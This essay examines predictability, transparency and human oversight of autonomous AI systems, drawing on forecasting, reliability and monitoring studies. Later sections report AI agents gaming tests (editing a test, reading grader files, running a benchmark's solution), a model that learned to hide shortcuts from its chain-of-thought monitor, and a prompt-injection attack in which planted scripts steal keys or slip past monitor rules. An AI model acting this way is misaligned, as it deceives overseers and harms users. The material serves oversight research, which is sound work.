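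Predicting what the hospital's supply cart will do next month requires a fuller version of the formula, because the cart's behavior then depends on what it learns in the meantime. In that version, the forecaster uses the whole history of tasks, outputs and results to predict a result some way into the future.

Both versions measure the predictability of outcomes. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave out actions because they want to forecast whether a system will succeed, not what it will produce. A researcher could measure the predictability of actions by replacing *V* with the system's next action.

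### Two cars with the same success rate

Suppose two driverless cars each complete 60 per cent of their trips, and each car encounters fog on 40 per cent of its trips. The first car fails on every foggy trip and no others, while the second fails at random, whatever the weather.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can do no better than give every trip a 0.6 chance of success. The average error is then the same for both cars:

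0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

A forecaster who knows whether there is fog can give the first car a probability of 1 on clear days and 0 on foggy ones, which reduces the error to 0. Knowing about the fog does not help with the second car, for which the lowest possible error is still 0.24.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the same point with six cars that all have an average performance of 62.5 per cent, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. A forecaster can predict one car's performance well from how winding the road is, and another's from how foggy it is. Predicting two others requires both facts. Simple formulas don't predict the last two well even when the forecaster knows both facts, and the performance of those cars may have no pattern at all.

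A car that often fails can still be useful if its owner knows when not to drive it. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions in which people can expect a system to work its *validity envelope*. Formally, this is the largest part of *E* in which the expected validity is at least *ω* and the average forecasting error is at most *σ*. Suppose each car's owner requires certain success and perfect forecasts, so that *ω* = 1 and *σ* = 0. The envelope then contains every clear trip for the car that fails in fog, but it is empty for the car that fails at random, because no one can identify a set of safe trips from facts known before departure.

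The Brier score depends partly on how often a system succeeds, which affects comparisons. If a car succeeds at random with probability *q*, the lowest possible error is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 for a car that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95 per cent. A system can therefore score as more predictable just because it succeeds more often, even if nobody gets better at telling which trips will fail.

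### Agents that repeat the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the company's servers.

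For each task, the researchers calculated the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, as does one that fails on all five. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The researchers also compared the kinds of action an agent took on each attempt, the order in which it took them, and how much time and money it spent.

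Consistency makes an agent easier to predict, because someone who has watched a consistent agent do a task once can foresee how it will do the task again. It helps less with tasks that nobody has seen the agent do.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Across attempts, they chose similar kinds of action but varied the order. By contrast, according to *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), an earlier study of six models and 19 tasks found that agents mostly used their tools in the same order but gave them different inputs. Which part of an agent's behaviour is stable may therefore depend on the tasks and tools.

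Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. If this is right, greater ability can make an agent's steps harder to predict even when its instructions and tools stay the same.

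### Confidence that comes from the agent itself

Rabanser and colleagues also report a score they call predictability, which measures how well an agent judges its own success, not how well an overseer can forecast. After each task, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded, then compared these ratings with the actual results in two ways.

Calibration measures whether an agent's ratings match how often it succeeded. A well-calibrated agent has succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80 per cent. Discrimination measures whether the ratings separate successes from failures. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher rating. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

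An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of its tasks and gives each one a 70 per cent chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help a supervisor decide which tasks to check.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the results an agent was most confident about would have raised the success rate appreciably for just two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

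The researchers chose this method because it is available to ordinary customers, who cannot inspect the internal workings of the leading models. But a rating after the event serves a different purpose from a forecast. If the supply cart finished its round and gave a 90 per cent probability that it had delivered everything, a supervisor could use that to decide which wards to check, but it would be too late to decide whether to send the cart.

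### Forecasts from outside the system

Researchers have also built programs that forecast an AI model's behavior without relying on the model's own confidence. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked a model the same question ten times, then trained a copy of it to read one chain of reasoning and estimate how likely the model was to give the same answer again.

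For one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often the answer recurred, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same reasoning without special training, reached only 0.22 and 0.27. All three were predicting the same model, so the difference came from the forecasters. This is why Zhou and colleagues' definition has to specify a class of forecasters.

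The trained forecaster's advantage depended on having seen similar questions in training. In tests with another model, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two sets of questions and applied them to a third without further training. The correlations fell to between 0.005 and 0.24. Similarly, an overseer who learns to predict a system's behavior well in one hospital might predict it less well in another.

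Measured predictability depends as much on what is being forecast as on who makes the forecast. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that earlier studies had mixed together: which tasks an agent will fail, and which of several attempts at the same task will fail. In the paper's example, a coding agent solved one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, in nine of ten attempts, and another in only one of ten.

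A forecaster that knows only these rates would give every attempt at the harder task the higher risk of failure. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 possible pairs of one failure and one success. The forecaster ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the 18 in which both attempts were at the same task. Counting each tie as half, it scores 0.90, which looks excellent, but it cannot predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

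The same happened with 80,036 recorded runs of coding agents. Forecasts based only on how often an agent had failed its other attempts at a task scored 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5, or chance, when the researchers compared attempts at the same task. A program that used the first five turns of each run scored 0.69 overall but only 0.54 within tasks. With 20 turns, its score within tasks rose to 0.65. In a second collection of 67,074 runs, its score within tasks was still at chance after 20 turns.

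It is therefore easier to predict which tasks these agents will fail than which attempts at the same task will fail. A manager with records of past attempts can use such predictions to decide which jobs to hand over, but they are less useful to a supervisor who is watching a run and has to decide whether to stop it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early would let an agent solve more tasks within a fixed computing budget only if the forecaster scored about 0.84 to 0.93 within tasks.

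Forecasts of success also leave out how an agent works through a task. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast both success and behavior for 100 models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They recorded 500 attempts by two of the models, then calculated how likely each of the 100 models would have been to take each recorded action, without having it act. They mapped the models, placing those with similar patterns of likelihoods close together.

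The researchers used the results of a model's neighbours on the map to forecast how often it would succeed at new tasks. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the real success rates, compared with 0.63 for forecasts based on model size. Neighbours also tended to act alike. In one task, 11 models succeeded by either a short route or a longer one, and a model was more likely to share its route with its neighbours than with models of similar size. The method worked less well elsewhere, and for MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks on web pages, model size predicted success better.

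Some organisations could forecast an agent's accuracy before installing it. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases to see which steps usually followed which. They simulated a simple agent that always took the most common next step, and forecast its accuracy from how common that step had been. The forecasts were, on average, within 3.4 percentage points of the agent's accuracy when measured against later purchases. Anyone with the records could predict exactly what this agent would do, so the result concerns how well past practice indicates the right step. An agent that chose its own steps would be harder to forecast from those records.

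### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on much simpler work. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each made up of four slight variations. When people without tools tried one question from each family, they got 91 per cent right. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times.

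The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

If the models' errors had fallen at random, the average would have been about 60 per cent, because small chances of error add up over 16 answers. The actual average was higher because many errors fell on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

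The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was nearly free of the second kind of error. It had a 97.9 per cent chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, and a 97.5 per cent chance of doing so all four times. Anyone who knew whether it had answered a question correctly once could therefore be almost certain whether it would do so again. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two figures were 83.6 and 52.6 per cent.

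Larger models were generally more reliable in this test, although Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The findings may differ partly because the two studies measure different things. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by Rabanser and colleagues' measure but scores zero on Kelly and colleagues', which counts only repeated success.

A model's answers to similar questions were a less reliable guide to its performance than its answers to the same question. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed just one of them and got the other three right every time. A user who had seen only those three would have had little reason to expect the failure. Other models' failures were more informative, because different models often failed the same question.

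People who relied on their own sense of what is difficult would also mispredict how models perform. Models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people found harder. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, whereas models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Even so, they show that a nearly perfect score on single tries can hide failures that matter to someone who needs the right answer every time.

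### Comparing models is not comparing degrees of autonomy

None of these results shows by itself that autonomy makes systems less predictable. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered one question at a time without tools, so they had hardly any autonomy, but their answers still varied. An agent that runs on such a model will be somewhat unpredictable however little autonomy it has.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that choose their own actions. Within each benchmark, they gave every model the same type of controlling program and the same tools, so their results show how models differ when they have much the same freedom. Agents were generally less consistent on GAIA, which lets them browse the web, than on τ-bench, which confines them to a simulated airline. But the extra freedom may not be the reason, because websites are also less predictable than a simulation and the tasks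 are different. Comparing driverless taxis with factory robots has the same problem.

The researchers link autonomy to how serious unpredictable failures are, not to how many occur. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work. They consider the same agent unacceptable if nobody checks its work, and recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy.

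Three other works come closer to varying autonomy itself. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes agents that built forecasting models from financial data. The agents received ten sets of instructions, ranging from an exact specification of the model to complete freedom over how to build it. Even the exact specification did not make the results repeatable. Most of the variation in how well the forecasts did came from differences between runs, and only 18 per cent came from the choice of language model. This breakdown does not show whether the variation grew as the agents gained freedom.

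*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents given ambiguous instructions were 28 per cent less consistent in the details they gave to their tools than agents given clear ones, and that this effect was stronger than that of the choice of model. Ambiguous instructions, like broad goals, leave more for the agent to decide. But they also leave unclear what the user wants, whereas a goal such as "keep every ward supplied with saline" can be both broad and clear. The drop in consistency may therefore be due to the lack of clarity.

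The same work traces 60 per cent of the differences between runs to the first two steps. Someone who watches an agent begin may therefore learn a good deal about the path it will take, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results suggest they will learn much less about whether it will succeed.

The third work, *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tests the effect of restricting agents' choices. It compares the same models on the same tasks with and without a "harness", a program that leads the agent through fixed stages, allows it one tool at each stage, checks its outputs and limits its retries. Across four combinations of model and task, the first harness made the agent's behaviour more reproducible in one and less reproducible in two, and had no detectable effect in the fourth.

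Four combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but they count against the assumption that an agent with fewer choices must be more predictable. One possible reason, based on Ashby's law, is that an agent with fewer responses can correct fewer disturbances.

### An experiment that would isolate autonomy

An experiment on autonomy would have to measure the predictability of actions and outcomes separately, and for more than one kind of forecaster. For example, suppose a bed blocks the main corridor on 40 per cent of the trips made by the line cart and the route cart. The line cart fails to deliver on those trips and succeeds on all others. The route cart makes a detour when the corridor is blocked. It delivers on 95 per cent of trips whether or not the corridor is clear, and its failures are random.

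A porter at the stores cannot see the corridor, but a supervisor can see it on a camera. The table shows the lowest Brier error each could achieve with a prediction made before the cart leaves.

| Forecast | Porter | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the line cart will set off along the main corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the line cart will deliver | 0.24 | 0 |
| Whether the route cart will set off along the main corridor | 0.24 | 0 |
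| Whether the route cart will deliver | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

More autonomy makes the cart's route harder for the porter to predict but its deliveries easier to predict. For the supervisor, the route is as predictable as before, and deliveries are slightly harder to predict because the line cart's failures all have a visible cause. A study of porters alone and a study of supervisors alone would therefore reach opposite conclusions about deliveries, each correct for the group it tested.

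Researchers could run the experiment with a single AI agent, using the same model, tools and tasks throughout and preventing it from learning between runs. They would change only how much it decides for itself:

1. In the first condition, the agent follows a complete list of steps.
2. In the second, it goes through fixed stages but chooses how to carry out each one.
3. In the third, it receives only the goal.

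In a randomly chosen half of the runs under each condition, something would go wrong that the instructions do not mention, such as a tool that stops working. This would separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of unpredictable surroundings. The researchers could also independently vary whether a person has to approve the agent's actions.

Before each run, forecasters would estimate how likely the agent was to take certain actions and to succeed. Some would be newcomers, some would be experienced users, and one could be a program trained on a fixed amount of data. Each would have to make forecasts under all three conditions, with equal practice in each. Otherwise people might do better with the list of steps only because they were more used to it.

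The researchers would need to run each task many times to tell whether forecasters had predicted which tasks would fail or which attempts at a task would fail. They would also need to report how often the agent succeeded, because if it succeeded more often when given only a goal, the Brier error for outcomes could fall for that reason alone. They could use discrimination to check whether forecasters had also become better at telling successes from failures.

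The argument that autonomy weakens foresight relies on the premise that unsettled behaviour is harder to foresee. If forecasts of both actions and outcomes got worse as the agent gained freedom, the premise would hold for both, at least for that agent and those tasks. If only forecasts of actions got worse, it would hold only for actions.

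## What transparency consists of and whether autonomy reduces it

In the cart example, a camera in the corridor let the supervisor predict all of the line cart's deliveries, although it didn't show how the cart works. People who ask for transparency may want to know what a machine is doing or how it works, among other things.

### What may be visible, and to whom

At least five things about a machine may be visible:

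- its design, meaning what its makers intended, which parts they chose and how they trained it
- its inner workings, meaning the processes in the finished machine that turn inputs into actions
- its current activity
- its reasons for a past act
- the record of changes to it since it left the factory, whether from updates or from learning

If engineers write a machine's program by hand, people can largely tell from its design how it works. This is not true of a trained machine. Even if the supply cart's manufacturer published the training method and every number in the cart's network, nobody might be able to tell which numbers led the cart to put Ward 6 first. Wood and Rebera add that people may not know which parts of a trained program come directly from its makers, which follow logically from what the makers put in, and which the system learned from its data.

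In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield proposes that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, an idea he calls radical. He names five groups who need this for different reasons: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. An elderly woman with a care robot should be able to ask why it just did something and get an answer she understands. Certifiers need technical details and verified test results. Investigators need a log of what happened before and during an accident, and Winfield thinks it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

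The table shows what four kinds of people might be able to find out about the supply cart, assuming a trained network drives it and the hospital keeps good logs.

| | Developer | Hospital staff | Accident investigator | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes | An outline, from the manual | Yes, if the developer hands it over | No |
| Inner workings | In part | No | In part | No |
| Current activity | Only if the cart reports back | Yes, on a screen | No, because they arrive later | Only what they can see |
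| Reasons for a past act | In part, from the logs | Whatever explanation the cart displays | In part, from the logs | No |
| Record of changes | Updates, but not always what the cart learned on the wards | Dates of updates | Yes, if a recorder stored them | No |

Visitors find out the least about the cart, although it could run into them. A light showing which way the cart was about to turn would help them, but publishing the cart's network would not. Laws that require transparency have to specify who must be able to find out what.

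### Héder's sources of opacity

Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, describes opacity as a barrier between engineers and what they have built. It arises when a system becomes so complex, and the team behind it so large, that no single person can understand it, even though all of its software can be inspected. His main concern is what he calls the design-time knowledge gap. A driver can see the road when deciding what to do, but the designers of a driverless car have to decide its conduct beforehand, without knowing which situations it will meet or exactly how it will behave in them.

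Trained networks are the best-known source of opacity, and Héder thinks they alone would largely prove his case. But he describes several other sources that would remain even if engineers could interpret every network.

Machines consist of layers. In a driverless car, the driving software runs on an operating system, which runs on computer hardware, which travels in a car. Each layer limits what the layer above can do without fully determining it, so engineers cannot work out how two layers will interact from a description of either one alone. Héder illustrates this with a chemical system made of DNA that plays perfect noughts and crosses. Its strategy cannot detect whether the chemicals are still able to carry it out. If such a system steered a vehicle, it might drive into acidic surroundings that ruined its chemistry. Engineers can prove that software will keep within certain limits, but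 the proof assumes that the layers below keep working, and the software's decisions can take those layers into conditions that damage them.

The machine's body matters too. Héder imagines two driverless cars that are identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey car has more accidents because pedestrians notice it less easily. Nobody had treated the paint as part of the driving system, and designers cannot list in advance every such feature that will matter.

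Processors slow down when they get hot, so a car may do fewer calculations on a warm day and recognise the same object less well. Engineers can guarantee a minimum processing speed, but Héder thinks it makes no sense to stop the car from calculating more when it can.

Much of what designers know is also only statistical. They can't know the exact braking distance on a given surface, and their training data may come from unusual drivers. Héder's example is Tesla, which trains its software on its customers' driving. The data therefore reflects the habits of people who can afford a Tesla and the roads of countries where many people own one. Nor can designers rule out that a pedestrian will jump to the side towards which the car swerves, or that someone will put a sticker on a road sign to fool the network.

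### How much of this opacity is permanent

Héder concludes that many of these obstacles are intrinsic to designing autonomous systems and that there is no hope of overcoming them. This is plausible if overcoming them means knowing everything relevant before the machine goes into use, but less plausible for other kinds of transparency.

Someone could know exactly what the car is doing, how it works and why it swerved, and still not know which way the pedestrian will jump. This unpredictability comes from the car's surroundings, so calling it opacity wrongly suggests that knowing more about the car would help to predict the jump.

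Several of the other obstacles disappear after the event. In Héder's own story, investigators compare the two cars and find that the paint caused the difference. A recorder could store the processor's temperature continuously, so that an investigator could tell whether heat had slowed the car before a crash. Engineers could even remove the effect of heat beforehand by fixing how much calculation goes into each decision. The car would then recognise objects less well on cool days than it otherwise could, so engineers would be trading some performance for transparency.

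The point about completeness still holds. Engineers can test the effect of paint once they think of it, but they cannot prove that they have thought of everything, and a proof about one layer always rests on assumptions about another. Héder expects that designers will have to learn about their systems by repeatedly trying them out with people, and that untested situations will still produce surprises.

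None of these sources depends on autonomy. A laptop also slows down in the heat, and Héder acknowledges that brighter cars may already be safer with people at the wheel. He thinks that nobody regulates the colour of ordinary cars because the driver, whom a court can punish, masks the problem. Without a driver, every decision moves to the design stage, when people know least about the situation. On this account, autonomy increases how much the designers need to know but does not make the car less transparent.

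### Opacity without autonomy, and autonomy without opacity

A hospital might use an image classifier to mark suspicious areas on X-rays for a doctor to examine. The classifier has almost no autonomy, because it only gives advice on the images it receives, but it runs on a large trained network, so nobody can say exactly why it marked one shadow and ignored another. The route cart is more autonomous, because it chooses its own way through the building. It is also more transparent, because engineers wrote its planning rules by hand and can trace any turn back to them. Wood and Rebera likewise regard systems built from explicit rules and symbols as generally transparent, along with some small trained models.

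| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent to its engineers** | Lift; line cart | Route cart with a rule-based planner |
| **Opaque to its engineers** | Image classifier that only advises | Supply cart or driverless taxi driven by a large trained network |

Some autonomous machines are transparent and others are opaque, and the same is true of machines without autonomy, so autonomy and opacity are different properties. They may still tend to occur together. It is hard to write rules for driving on a busy street, so engineers are likely to train a neural network for the task, and they also have reason to let the machine choose its own actions there. A survey of machines in use might therefore find that the more autonomous ones are more opaque, even if autonomy does not contribute to their opacity.

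Some kinds of autonomy reduce some kinds of transparency. When a machine works without an operator, nobody may be watching what it does. If it also keeps learning, the record of changes grows, and an inspection from a month ago no longer describes the machine accurately. But autonomy can make the reasons for a past act easier to find. A porter who pushes a trolley the long way round may have forgotten why by the next day. If an autonomous cart stores its map and sensor readings, an engineer can run the planner again on the same data and see which routes it rejected and how long it expected each to take.

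### Why opacity and autonomy are worse together

Wood and Rebera argue that autonomy makes the risks of opacity worse. Their example, the threat-detection program that does no harm while a person checks its results but may kill someone when built into a weapon, supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system is opaque, its users may not know which mistakes it could make or what would cause them.
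2. They therefore cannot reliably prevent those mistakes by restricting where and how they use the system.
3. If the system is also autonomous, there may be nobody who can stop a mistake once it has begun.
4. Therefore, a system that is both opaque and autonomous can lack both of the protections that would keep its mistakes from causing harm.

Opacity and a lack of human review together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an identification program would make 1,000 mistakes in a year, and users who understood it could avoid 80 per cent of them, for instance by not using it at dusk. A person who reviews its results catches 90 per cent of the remaining mistakes. A transparent program with a reviewer then leads to 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 harmful mistakes a year. An opaque program with a reviewer leads to 100, a transparent one without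 a reviewer to 200, and an opaque one without a reviewer to 1,000. Opacity therefore adds 80 harmful mistakes with a reviewer and 800 without one.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is good at the job and that opacity does not affect how well they do it. Wood and Rebera doubt that reviewers can always intervene, because in high-frequency trading, for example, nobody is fast enough. A reviewer who approved everything would catch no mistakes, so an opaque program would do as much harm with that reviewer as with none. The comparison also holds the program's accuracy fixed. If a trained network made far fewer mistakes than a program with readable rules, the network could be safer even without a reviewer.

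### Seeing into a system and foreseeing what it will do

Transparency is neither sufficient nor necessary for predictability. Anyone can understand how a die works without being able to predict how it will land, and a family with regular hours can predict what its learning thermostat will do without knowing how it works.

People often ask for explanations because they hope to anticipate what the system will do next time. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested whether explanations help people do this, and whether people can tell how well they predict a system. Their questionnaire asks people how much they agree with six statements, one of which is that they can tell which responses the system is likely to give.

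In the first test, 200 people rated the predictability of an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The five versions of the test differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the program treated the same shape. Ratings differed markedly between versions, so people's sense of predictability did respond to the evidence they saw.

The other study, also with 200 people, used a real program that classifies the mood of a sentence as positive or negative by looking up a score for each word and adding the scores. It often makes mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each participant studied 20 invented restaurant reviews with the program's classifications, then predicted how it would classify new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

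The researchers divided the participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups used the ordinary program, which always gives the same verdict on the same sentence. Some of these groups saw no explanation, some saw a heatmap that coloured each word by its importance, and some saw the same information as a bar chart. Half of the six groups could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups saw no explanations and used versions with moderate or large random noise in the word scores.

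People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts did, but the form of explanation had no detectable effect on how many verdicts they predicted correctly. People made fewer correct predictions about the noisy versions of the program but did not rate them as less predictable, even though the 20 examples included repeated sentences that could have revealed the randomness. Across all 200 people, the correlation between how predictable the program felt and how well they predicted it was only 0.05.

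The two measures were related to some extent. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, such as trust and the time people took, those who felt more able to predict the program did somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own opinion of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program. They could not do this with the coloured shapes, because nobody has a prior view of what belongs in class A. If this is right, people may most overestimate how well they understand a machine when it does something they could do themselves, such as driving or carrying supplies.

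With only 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations. The explanations showed how much each word mattered but not whether it counted as positive or negative, and participants who knew that might have predicted more verdicts correctly. They were at least accurate, because the program works by adding up word scores. Explanations of a large network may not be accurate, since they usually come from a separate method that only approximates what the network does.

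These results matter for Héder's proposal to test autonomous systems with people to see which ones users *feel* they can predict. A hospital that did this could choose a cart with an attractive display over one whose movements staff could actually predict. It would do better to ask staff where each cart will go next and count how often they are right.

### An AI agent's written reasoning

Many AI agents run on reasoning models, whose written reasoning looks like an ideal source of transparency because it is in plain language and appears before the action it concerns. Suppose a coding agent changes a test so that a faulty program passes. An overseer who sees only the change could mistake it for an honest correction of a bad test. The overseer can tell the difference if the agent has just written that the fault is too hard to fix and that changing the test would be quicker.

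OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In its experiments, GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, to catch it exploiting flaws in its coding tasks instead of solving them.

The method depends on the model continuing to write down what matters, and training can change that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that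 the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An overseer who counted only the mentions of shortcuts would have thought that training was fixing the problem. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the features that indicate them, there were about 1,260 at the end of training for every 1,000 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

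In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the drop in mentions. It is still a single small run, and the model mentioned most of its shortcuts even at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

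Models may also differ in how well they can control this text. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at it than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not exist yet. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening while agents are doing longer tasks with more autonomy. The two trends could have separate causes. The Google run changed only what the model's training penalised and left the model's freedom to act the same.

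An agent's reasoning may also be hidden from some people and not others. Some companies encrypt it before sending it to customers, so customers can see what the agent did but can't read its reasoning.

### What an agent's log leaves out

An agent also keeps a log of its actions and their results. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a log records individual actions, such as running a script, but not what the script then does. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker hides a script among an agent's instructions. The log shows one command that finished successfully, but the script has sent the user's private security keys to an outside computer.

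The AgentSpy system monitors an agent from outside by running it in an isolated environment and recording the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system. The record shows which programs ran, which files they opened and which other computers they contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote about itself.

Bühler and colleagues used AgentSpy to examine how agents passed their tests. They gave agents running on three recent models 77 tasks, each with written guidance and often helper scripts, and ran every task three times. In 88 combinations of model and task, the agent passed all the tests on all three runs. Two of the researchers inspected AgentSpy's reports on these successes. In 16 of the 88 combinations (18.2 per cent), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant website. In 15 (17.0 per cent), at least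 one run reached the result without using some or all of the guidance.

An agent that looks around its folders may do no harm, and one that ignores part of the guidance may have found a better method. But in six combinations, the agent read the files that would grade its work, and in two it ran the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer. All of these cases came from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, one of the three models, so the other two succeeded without either kind of cheating.

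A correct answer can also rest on a weak method. In one task, the agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. It searched for three suspicious titles in a database and on the web but found no clear match, and a search script that came with the guidance failed because a component was missing. The agent then declared the three references invented, mainly because their identifying codes looked odd. It was right and passed all nine tests. A user who saw only the test results might trust it with another bibliography, where it could reject a genuine reference because of an unusual code.

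AgentSpy's record shows what an agent did but not why. When the two researchers could not tell what the agent was trying to achieve in a run, they went back to its own log and reasoning. The outside record and the agent's account are useful together because each can be checked against the other.

Even a complete record of actions does not show which of them are dangerous. In a separate test, the researchers planted malicious scripts in the guidance for five tasks, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of these attacks and raised no false alarms in the other runs. The four they missed were all the same attack, in which the script added an outside address to the settings of the user's project. The agent was allowed to change those settings, and nothing would leave the computer until the agent later sent the project's files to that address.

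## What human oversight requires as autonomy grows

In the attack that AgentSpy's rules missed, an overseer could have prevented the theft by noticing the new address, recognising the danger and deleting the address in time. Human oversight involves foreseeing what a system may do, watching what it does, intervening when something goes wrong, and reviewing its conduct afterwards. Each step depends on different knowledge, so autonomy may weaken one without affecting the others.

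### What each step needs

Before a hospital lets an autonomous supply cart onto the wards, staff decide where it may go and what it may carry. They have to know what kinds of things it might do and how bad each would be, but they don't have to predict its route on a given day. A rough idea is enough if the worst it can do is deliver lunch late, but if it could take the only defibrillator off a ward, staff have to foresee that possibility even if it is unlikely.

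Watching the cart depends on transparency about its current activity. A supervisor doesn't need to know how the cart's network works, but does need some expectation of what the cart should be doing. For example, a screen showing the cart in lift B at midnight is useful only to someone who knows whether it should be there.

To intervene well, a supervisor has to predict what will happen with and without the intervention. Stopping a cart in a doorway, for example, may block a fire exit. These predictions need to cover only the next few seconds or minutes. Correcting a system takes more knowledge than stopping it. To change a bad restocking policy, a supervisor first has to find out what the policy is.

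Review relies on records of what the system did, and often on knowing why, but it doesn't require forecasts. However, hospitals review an autonomous supply cart's past deliveries mainly to improve future ones, so the findings have to apply to the cart as it works now. They may not if the cart has kept learning since those deliveries.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and proposes four conditions a person must meet to do this effectively. They need causal power over the system or its effects, which they lack if, for example, their only control is a broken stop button. They also need epistemic access to the relevant facts, though not perfect knowledge. The other two conditions are self-control, which is the ability to choose any course of action open to them and carry it through,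 and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

The paper argues that anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

The causal power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard its advice.

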